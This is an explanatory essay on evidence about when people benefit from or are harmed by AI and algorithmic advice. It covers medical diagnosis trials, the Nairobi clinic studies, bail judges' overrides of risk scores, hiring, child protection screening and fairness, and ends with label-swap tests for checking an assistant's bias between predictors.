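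### What doctors did with wrong advice

In these trials the advice was mostly good, and the loss came from not using it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of bad advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

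All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in how to use and question language models, so such training doesn't fully protect against wrong advice. The trial shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but it had no group without AI, so we can't tell how either group would have done unaided.

Expertise probably gives some protection against bad advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes a study by Kücking and colleagues in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect recommendations from a clinical AI. Explanations are a less reliable safeguard. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which advice from a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures showed the basis for the advice.

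Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured gains and losses in the same experiment. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. In this experiment it ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each of 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

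The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No control group reconsidered its answers without CORA, but reconsidering alone can't explain much of the gain, because all 110 corrections followed a correct answer from CORA. In the other 44 cases where a doctor started out wrong, CORA was also wrong, and none of those doctors found the right answer.

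Chanda and colleagues' figures also imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of these cases, so the doctors gained a lot but did not reach complementarity, which would have required beating CORA alone. A doctor who always knew whether to trust CORA or their own judgment would have scored 94%.

Doctors were more likely to follow CORA when they thought a citation supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, doctors switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer 35% of the time if they thought a citation supported CORA's and 92% if they didn't. The last two figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions. The doctors also judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so the citations may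 not have caused the switching. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source.

Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, produced very different balances of gains and losses:

| Task | Decisions with AI | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Lung pathology | 5,264 | 477 | 32 |
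| Tumour cell estimates | 560 | 29 | 38 |

The lung results come from a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI made for this work. Going by the table, accuracy rose from about 83% to 91% with the AI, still well short of the AI's own 98%. Ignoring correct advice was a much bigger problem in this trial than accepting wrong advice. The AI was wrong in only 2.3% of the readings, so it had few chances to mislead the pathologists, and only 12 of the 32 losses met the researchers' strict definition of adopting an AI error. The pathologists remained wrong in 428 readings, and in at least 308 of those the AI had displayed the right answer.

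In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They switched to the AI's side of that threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, but most of those changes were for the worse. Rarely accepting AI advice therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because the advice people do accept may be wrong. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

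Wrong advice can also do harm without changing anyone's mind. *What's the Difference?* describes another pathology study in which the AI repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate and so reinforced the mistake. A count of changed answers would not include this harm, because the pathologist was wrong both before and after the advice.

### The Nairobi clinics

All of these studies used prepared cases. The best evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and an internship. Penda's software sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice the officer can open. Red requires the officer to read a warning before continuing, but the officer can still overrule it.

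In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to officers with and without this tool. Doctors who didn't know which visits had used AI reviewed a sample of the notes. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The median visit took about three minutes longer. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and most patients didn't respond.

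OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. The reviewing doctors saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged officers to write fuller ones, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better notes rather than better care. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors.

In the first month, officers with the tool acted on few of its warnings, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues to promote it, and told officers how often they left red warnings unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the other group, where the software recorded warnings without showing them. The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this later period. The model was GPT-4o throughout,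 so much of the benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026) followed with a larger test of patients' health. It is probably the strongest trial of the year, because it was randomised, took place in working clinics and measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which again used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms.

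Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were instead 23% lower in the AI group. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear effect. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and the busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in odds, not a fall in the number of failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

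The documented quality of care did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would approve of the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only about 20% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of those the officer hadn't fully followed the advice. Since nearly all the advice was sound, officers probably made more errors by not fully following good warnings than by following bad ones.

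Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm caused by the tool but caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Neither study measured how well GPT-4o would have diagnosed these patients alone, so we don't know whether the model or the officers were more accurate. The tool worked from the officers' notes, so its advice was limited by what they had noticed and written down.

### When the doctor stops being the better predictor

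A comparison between a doctor and an algorithm can go out of date if the doctor's skills change, and a doctor who relies on AI every day may get less practice at the part of the job the AI does. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced a system that highlights possible growths on the screen.

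In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, on examinations without the AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and its plausible range is about 2 to 10 points. If the patients in the two periods were similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five people in whom they would previously have found them.

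That condition is the main problem with the study. It was observational, so anything else that changed while the doctors gained experience with AI could have caused the drop. The workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their earlier rate without it. A loss of skill that outweighed the AI's help could explain this, but so could the heavier workload or healthier patients. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have been less attentive without the highlighting they had come to expect, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

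The Nairobi study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the signals, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that officers learned from the warnings. Some may only have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool, and nobody tested them after taking it away. The two systems also gave people different kinds of practice, since the colonoscopy system pointed out growths while the doctor was still looking, whereas the Nairobi tool commented on decisions that officers had already written down. Agweyu and colleagues, who cite the Polish study, say researchers still need to find out which designs build skill and which erode it. A convincing test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then assess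 all of them without it.

If the loss is real, it makes choosing between predictors harder. A track record from before the AI arrived may overrate the cardiologist, and one collected while the cardiologist was using AI doesn't measure the cardiologist alone. A model that accurately estimated the cardiologist's declining skill would also escalate fewer cases, since its threshold falls with the human's accuracy, and the cardiologist would then get even less practice.

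### Conditions for help and harm

Advice can improve a decision only when the doctor is wrong and the AI is right, and can spoil one only when the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. Let a be the share of useful corrections the doctor accepts, and s the share of correct answers the doctor surrenders to bad advice. Then

change in accuracy = a × P(doctor wrong, AI right) − s × P(doctor right, AI wrong)

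In the dermatology experiment, a was 64% and s was 35%. If the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and their accuracies are h and m, the advice helps when

m ÷ (1 − m) > (s ÷ a) × h ÷ (1 − h)

An AI would have to be more than about 83% accurate to help a cardiologist who is right 90% of the time and responds to advice as the dermatologists did. The AI can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the doctor and still help, which fits the pooled finding for stronger humans. For every 100 patients, a risk score that is right only half the time would lead the cardiologist to correct about 3 wrong diagnoses and abandon about 16 correct ones, lowering the cardiologist's accuracy from 90% to 77%.

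A cardiologist who knew how poor the score was would presumably defer to it less often. But to accept 64% of its useful corrections without any overall loss, the cardiologist would have to give up fewer than about 7% of correct answers to it. Few people could be that selective without some clue to which predictions were wrong. The people classifying birds must have been unusually selective. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they could have reached 90% by accepting about 80% of the useful corrections and giving up only 10% of their correct answers.

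The AI's accuracy is therefore only one of the conditions. An apparent improvement in the advice can raise both a and s. Citations, for example, were associated with higher values of both in the dermatology experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people were less likely to fix an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took more work.

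The effect of advice also depends on whether it gives an answer or a reason to look again. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow signal prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. GPT-4o couldn't have heard the sound, and Njeri says she would have missed it without the signal. If the signal had been wrong, she would have lost a minute or so and still made the diagnosis herself.

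## Courts, child protection and hiring: when the person knows something the algorithm does not

The clinical officer in Nairobi could check the software's warning by listening to the boy's heart, but a judge has no similar way to check a warning about a defendant and may never learn whether it was right. Most of the evidence from courts, child protection and hiring concerns conventional risk scores and statistical models, not language models. It is still relevant to an assistant that chooses between predictors, because it shows how people are affected when a decision moves from a person to a score, or back.

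### Outcomes that nobody sees

Soon after an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether to release the defendant until trial. Some released defendants miss their court dates or commit new crimes, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. A jailed defendant can do neither, so nobody finds out whether jail was necessary. Employers have the same problem with the applicants they reject, and so do child protection agencies, which can't observe how a child they removed would have fared at home. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, point out that this complicates comparisons between judges and algorithms, because judges' past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

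Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 70 defendants, of whom 12 commit misconduct. To keep the comparison fair, a risk score also gets to release 70, starting with the lowest risks. The two agree on most of the defendants but not all:

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 9 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 3 |
| Only the score | 10 | unknown |
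| Neither | 20 | unknown, but irrelevant here |

The score is the better predictor if fewer than 3 of the ten low-scoring defendants whom the judge jailed would have committed misconduct if released. The judge saw all 70 low-scoring defendants and chose to jail these ten, perhaps because of something the score doesn't record, so the 15% misconduct rate among the 60 who were released may not apply to them. If it did, the expected number would be 1.5, which favours the score.

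*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) fills this gap by using the other judges in the same court. Cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so all the judges see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. Suppose a judge who releases 80% of low-scoring defendants sees misconduct in 14% of those released, and a judge who releases 90% sees it in 16%. If that trend continues, a judge who releases all of them would see misconduct in 18%, or about 12.6 of the 70 low-scoring defendants. Nine of those cases are already known, which leaves 3.6 among the unseen ten. The judge's own ten produced only 3, so the judge did slightly better than the score, and the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

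The weak point is the extended line, since no judge releases everyone. Angelova and colleagues drew it in several ways and got similar results. Without it, they would have to assume the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, and in their data the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

A language model that reads track records would face the same gap. In the recidivism version of the betting experiment, every past case came with a true outcome. A real court could supply outcomes only for the defendants it released, so the judge's record would leave out every decision to jail someone. With those cases missing, a model could count the correct predictions perfectly and still choose the weaker source.

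### Overruling the algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that the judges also had at the hearing. In their simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. They also built a model to predict the judges' decisions, and following its predictions would have worked better than what the judges actually decided. Such a model keeps a judge's general habits but drops the variation from case to case, so Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the harm from the judges' inconsistency outweighed the benefit of their extra information.

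The New York study compared judges with an algorithm they never used. Angelova and colleagues studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges already had risk scores and a recommendation for each defendant. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the judges jailed 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released and released 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have jailed.

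Some of those judges may have wanted to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, as in the example above. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. 90% of the judges had a higher rate, and on average their overrides added 2.4 percentage points of misconduct among released defendants, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overruling the algorithm at random.

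Poor feedback may be part of the reason, since judges learn only slowly whether the defendants they release reoffend and never learn whether the ones they jail would have. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) had members of the public predict whether defendants would reoffend. People did about as well as the algorithms under the conditions of an earlier study, which told them the right answer after each prediction. The algorithms predicted better on three other sets of cases, and the gap was especially large when people got no immediate feedback.

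Hiring shows a similar pattern. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a constant problem (the median worker left after 99 days), so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

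A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. Hoffman and colleagues divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and openings. For instance, a manager with two green applicants, two yellow ones and two openings could make at most four exceptions, by hiring both yellows ahead of both greens. Hiring one of each would be one exception, a rate of 25%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

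Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation above the average was associated with job stays about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test lacked, those who made more exceptions should have found better workers. Some applicants who were passed over one month were hired at the same place later, which reveals some of the outcomes that are normally missing. Yellow applicants who were passed over and hired later stayed about 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and green applicants stayed about 14% longer.

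The study was observational, and the researchers had no data on job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. That explanation is less likely because the results held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at months with enough green applicants to fill every opening. They also found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for their shorter stays by working faster. But the firms got their 25% improvement while managers still had the final say, so the study supports giving managers a test more directly than it supports taking the decision away from them. The managers rarely supervised the people they hired, and the job was simple, so the result may not carry over to a surgeon choosing a colleague.

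### The judges whose overrides helped

The remaining 10% of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overruled it. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably lies in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

To check this, Angelova and colleagues trained another algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed it, so they must have been adding something useful. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, as the New York judges had.

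In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's financial resources, while the weaker ones reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on warning signs that predict a lot. They became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a hearing for someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, though that arrest is not evidence about the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and a survey can't establish that judges really use the factors they name. The evidence does fit the idea that most judges wrongly believe they have useful information the algorithm lacks, while a few really do have it.

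A court couldn't easily pick out the better judges from their CVs. The two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Identifying the better judges takes a long record of decisions and a method for handling the missing outcomes. An assistant that always preferred the algorithm would be right for nine in ten of these judges, but it would also overrule the few who should have been followed.

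### Giving a judge the score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a score based on a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It contributes to a recommendation either to release the defendant on a promise to return or to require cash bail, money the defendant must deposit to go free. In each of 1,891 cases, the judge was randomly assigned to see or not see the score and the recommendation.

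Randomising whether the judge sees the score is another way around the missing outcomes. Suppose the judge sees the score for 100 defendants and not for another 100. About the same number in each group should be people who would behave well if released. Nobody knows that number, but say it is 80. If the judge releases 62 of them without the score and 65 with it, showing the score has prevented 3 unnecessary demands for bail. The difference would still be 3 if the true number were 75 or 85. The other kind of mistake, releasing someone who then commits misconduct, is visible in both groups.

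With the score, the judge disagreed with its recommendation in about 25% of cases, down from about 30% without it. But the judge's decisions got no more accurate by any measure Ben-Michael and colleagues used, and the judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the score.

Following the recommendation automatically would have led to cash bail demands in about 36% of cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that many more of the demands would have been unnecessary. For violent crime, this follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because about 5% of the defendants went on to commit a new violent crime. If the true share who would do so is close to that, at least 31 of the 36 demands per 100 defendants would be unnecessary by this measure, compared with at least 20 per 100 defendants for the judge.

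This result can be consistent with the finding that algorithms beat most judges, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared only how well the judges and the algorithm distinguished higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. In Dane County, the algorithm's recommendations were also stricter than the judge's decisions. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still lead to worse decisions if someone sets its cut-off too low, much as the checklist for blood clots cleared too few patients. The trial also covered very few decision-makers (another research team describes it as an evaluation of a single judge), and they may have been better than most judges.

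How much the extra strictness matters depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. The judge alone was clearly better than the score alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, the judge was better even if unnecessary bail is only about a third as bad as a new violent offence. If violent crime is ten times as bad as unnecessary bail, the data don't clearly favour either.

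Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3 the facts that go into the score, told it to act as a Dane County judge and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the real judge and less accurate overall. Llama 3 replaced the judge rather than advising one, so the test doesn't show how a judge would have used its opinion, and newer models might do better. But one version of Llama 3 never chose the probation officer in the recidivism bets. If an assistant with the same preference had handed Dane County's decisions to the score, about 11 more defendants in every 100 would have faced cash bail.

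*Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomised trial of the same score, in Utah, which compares judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone. The researchers use generative AI to account for what judges read in the affidavits that give the reasons for an arrest. This helps to measure what a judge might know beyond the score's inputs, which earlier studies mostly had to infer.

A wider review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to advice and which judges respond most.

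### Following advice for cover

Judges may follow or ignore a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that when a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's decision is easier to defend if it followed an official recommendation.

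In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. The algorithm had not become more accurate before the election, so the judges were probably protecting themselves. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) likewise finds that bureaucratic, legal and political pressures shape how judges use risk scores.

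Judges may follow a score because doing so protects them from blame, so a court would learn little about whether they trust it by counting how often they follow it. Similarly, a manager might accept an assistant's advice to use the algorithm mainly because nobody gets blamed for following the system.

### Child protection workers and the missing allegation

The phone call that starts each case gives child protection workers information that the algorithm lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show miscalculated scores to some workers. The workers had begun to take the tool into account, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

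They could probably do this because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history themselves. The fault shows that people can catch a score that doesn't match the other facts they have, but it is harder to notice that a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular family, as the bail judges' overrides suggest. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that more of the families selected for investigation received services after the tool was introduced. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the agency could have contributed.

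*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers meet each morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and they have time and staff for only about 30% of them. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score reflects the predicted probability that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years, which ranges from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. It is based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and does not use the new allegation. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and the teams recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

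Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The benefit seems to have come mainly from the worst cases. The share of children in the top 1% of the index fell by about 60%, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of abuse, since children have accidents and some abuse never leads to a hospital visit.

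The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those who were in better health. According to notes from their meetings, with a summary of the family's history in front of them, the teams spent more of the discussion on things the score didn't cover, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. The score seems to have helped by freeing the workers to use their own information rather than by determining their decisions.

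The children at highest risk may also not be the ones an investigation would help most. Suppose an investigation would lower one child's risk of harm only from 40% to 38%, because the agency already knows the family well, but would lower another's from 15% to 5%. The first child has the higher score, but investigating the second prevents five times as much harm. Grimon and Mills think the teams may have taken this into account.

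Legal and practical constraints prevented a test of the algorithm alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it could have done. They concluded that workers with the score probably outperformed both the algorithm alone and workers alone. That would be complementarity, which the medical trials rarely found. The workers had several advantages over the bail judges. They decided as a group, they knew what the score left out, and the missing information was central to the case. The study doesn't show which advantage mattered most, though the score improved fairness more in larger teams.

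### Whose mistakes

Suppose there are 200 defendants, 100 from each of two neighbourhoods, and two scores that each misjudge 20 of them. The first score makes ten mistakes in each neighbourhood, while the second makes two in the first neighbourhood and 18 in the second. Both are 90% accurate, but people in the second neighbourhood have good reason to object to the second score.

Automatically following the recommendation in Dane County would have increased unnecessary bail demands, most clearly for non-white defendants, although the score doesn't use race. The Colorado trial found that people and the algorithm could each limit the other's unfairness. Teams working without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors. Showing teams the score reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, without a detectable increase in harm.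 Only about 170 of the children were Black, so this part of the result needs confirmation. The workers' judgement seems to have protected Hispanic and low-income children, whom the algorithm alone would have sent for investigation more often.

A fair score can also lead to unfair decisions if people read it differently for different groups, and an audit of the score alone would miss this. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced hypothetical defendants, some with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poor defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%.

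Selective outcomes also affect algorithms, which learn from the same incomplete records that researchers struggle with. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studied this problem in the screening of job applications. A manager who is biased against a group will still interview a few of its members if his decisions are inconsistent enough. Those interviews give the algorithm evidence that the manager was wrong, which it can use to learn to do better. If the manager rejects the whole group every time, the algorithm has no such evidence and will repeat the bias or make it worse. The inconsistency that made the New York judges less accurate can therefore also help an algorithm improve on human decisions.

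### Reasons and the right to a human decision

Some decisions shouldn't depend on predicted risk. In the Colorado county, state law requires an investigation when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child's score is low. The agency also shouldn't investigate a family with a long history and a high score if the new allegation wouldn't count as abuse or neglect. Bail law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, however, judges may pursue several aims, including punishment, so even a score that predicted reoffending perfectly would address only one of them.

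People may also be entitled to reasons. A defendant can show that a record is wrong if she is told she is being held in jail because she missed two court dates and one of them was a clerical error, but not if she is told only that her score is 5. *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* refers to a right to explanation for algorithmic decisions, but adds that it is still unclear how to put this right into practice.

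That doesn't necessarily favor a human decision. The bail score in Angelova and colleagues' study adds up points for a short list of facts, and the report to the judge lists them all, so a defendant's lawyer could check the sum. A judge's stated reasons may leave out things that influenced the decision, such as an out-of-state address or a violent case heard the day before. But the Colorado workers got no explanation of why a particular child's score was high. A language model can write a fluent justification for either choice, but it helps the defendant only if the facts it mentions determined the model's answer.

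The case for a human decision rests more on responsibility. A judge can hear an objection, change her mind and answer for the result, and some people would want that even from a judge who predicts less well. The field studies at least suggest how much accuracy they might give up for it. With the average judge in Angelova and colleagues' city, the loss is about 2.4 extra cases of misconduct for every 100 people released. In the Colorado county there seems to be no loss, because the workers' decisions were probably better than the algorithm's would have been.

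## Safeguards that keep the better predictor in the decision

The Colorado workers probably did better with the score than without it, but it took a randomised trial to find out. Few hospitals could run a trial for every assistant they buy, but they can test an assistant cheaply before using it, change the information it receives, and control when the doctor sees its advice.

### Swapping the labels

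A label-swap test checks whether the words "cardiologist" and "algorithm" affect the assistant's choice when the evidence stays the same. The hospital shows the assistant the same two track records in two separate prompts, swapping which record is credited to the cardiologist and which to the algorithm. An assistant that follows the evidence picks the same record both times. If the assistant picks the algorithm both times, it has switched records because of the label.

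Suppose the hospital does this with 200 different pairs of records and gets these results:

| Choice across the two prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The stronger record both times | 150 |
| The weaker record both times | 10 |
| The algorithm both times | 30 |
| The cardiologist both times | 10 |

The chosen record changed in 40 pairs, or 20%. That isn't evidence of bias in itself, because a model choosing at random would change records half the time. The direction of the changes matters more:

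bias = (algorithm both times − cardiologist both times) ÷ all pairs = (30 − 10) ÷ 200 = 10 percentage points

The assistant is therefore 10 percentage points more likely to choose a record when the record is labeled as the algorithm's. If the labels made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 tests.

For an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% threshold, the hospital needs roughly

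pairs = 7.85 × c ÷ b²

where b is the bias and c is the share of pairs in which the chosen record changes. With a ten-point bias and changes in 20% of pairs, that is about 157 pairs, or 314 prompts. An erratic model that changes records half the time would need about 390 pairs, so 400 is a safe number to plan for.

The records should include some in which the expert and the algorithm performed similarly or tied. The betting experiment by Bo and colleagues, a label-swap test that compared averages rather than matched pairs, implies a bias of only about 3 points for the larger 2026 models when one source was clearly better. If those models do choose the algorithm in about three out of four ties, their bias on tied records would be nearly 50 points, and about 20 pairs would probably be enough to detect it. The hospital should decide beforehand how much bias it will accept in ties.

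The prompt should present both sources in the same way, without saying that the user built one of them. The hospital should vary the order of the sources separately from their labels, and use the job titles that will appear in practice. Bajaj and Tiganj found that models treat an expert's answer very differently from a friend's, so a test with "a person" might miss a bias for or against "a cardiologist".

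### Hiding the labels, or doing the counting in code

If the test finds a bias, the hospital can call the predictors "Source A" and "Source B". In Bo and colleagues' control experiment, the models as a group had no consistent preference between two algorithms with neutral names. Neutral names don't help a model that counts badly, but ordinary software can count the correct predictions and put the totals in the prompt. If the choice depends only on the two track records, the software can also make it, and there's little reason to involve a language model.

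The drawback is that a label can carry real information. Suppose the cardiologist was right about seven of the last ten patients and the score about six. Software that sees only these records expects the cardiologist to be right 67% of the time and the score 58%, so it picks the cardiologist. But the hospital may recognise the score as one it has already tested on 2,000 of its own patients, with 85% accuracy. Even if it treats that test as worth only 100 cases, because its patients may have changed since, the score's expected accuracy is

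(85 + 6) ÷ (100 + 10) ≈ 83%

Hiding the name would lead to the wrong choice here. The hospital can avoid this by including the earlier test's result as a number, so that the evidence affects the choice without any influence from the word "algorithm".

Other information is harder to turn into a number. The label "cardiologist" implies that the source may have examined the patient, which matters if the patient has a condition the score doesn't record. The hospital could compare the records without labels, then reveal the labels and ask whether anything about this patient justifies an exception. Revealing the labels could bring the bias back, so the hospital should record how often the second step reverses the first and in which direction.

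Even when the labels are hidden, a model could learn to recognise the human source from a few predictions of zero risk. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an experiment on predicting whether defendants would break their release terms. People working without advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their predictions, while the algorithm never did.

### Testing whether the doctor adds information

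Even if the score wins on average, the cardiologist may have useful information that it lacks. The hospital can check with the swapping test that Alur and colleagues used on emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The steps are:

1. Pair patients who have the same values, or nearly the same, on everything the score uses.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' real decisions about these patients.
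3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and find how often the shuffled decisions contain fewer errors than the real ones, splitting ties at random.

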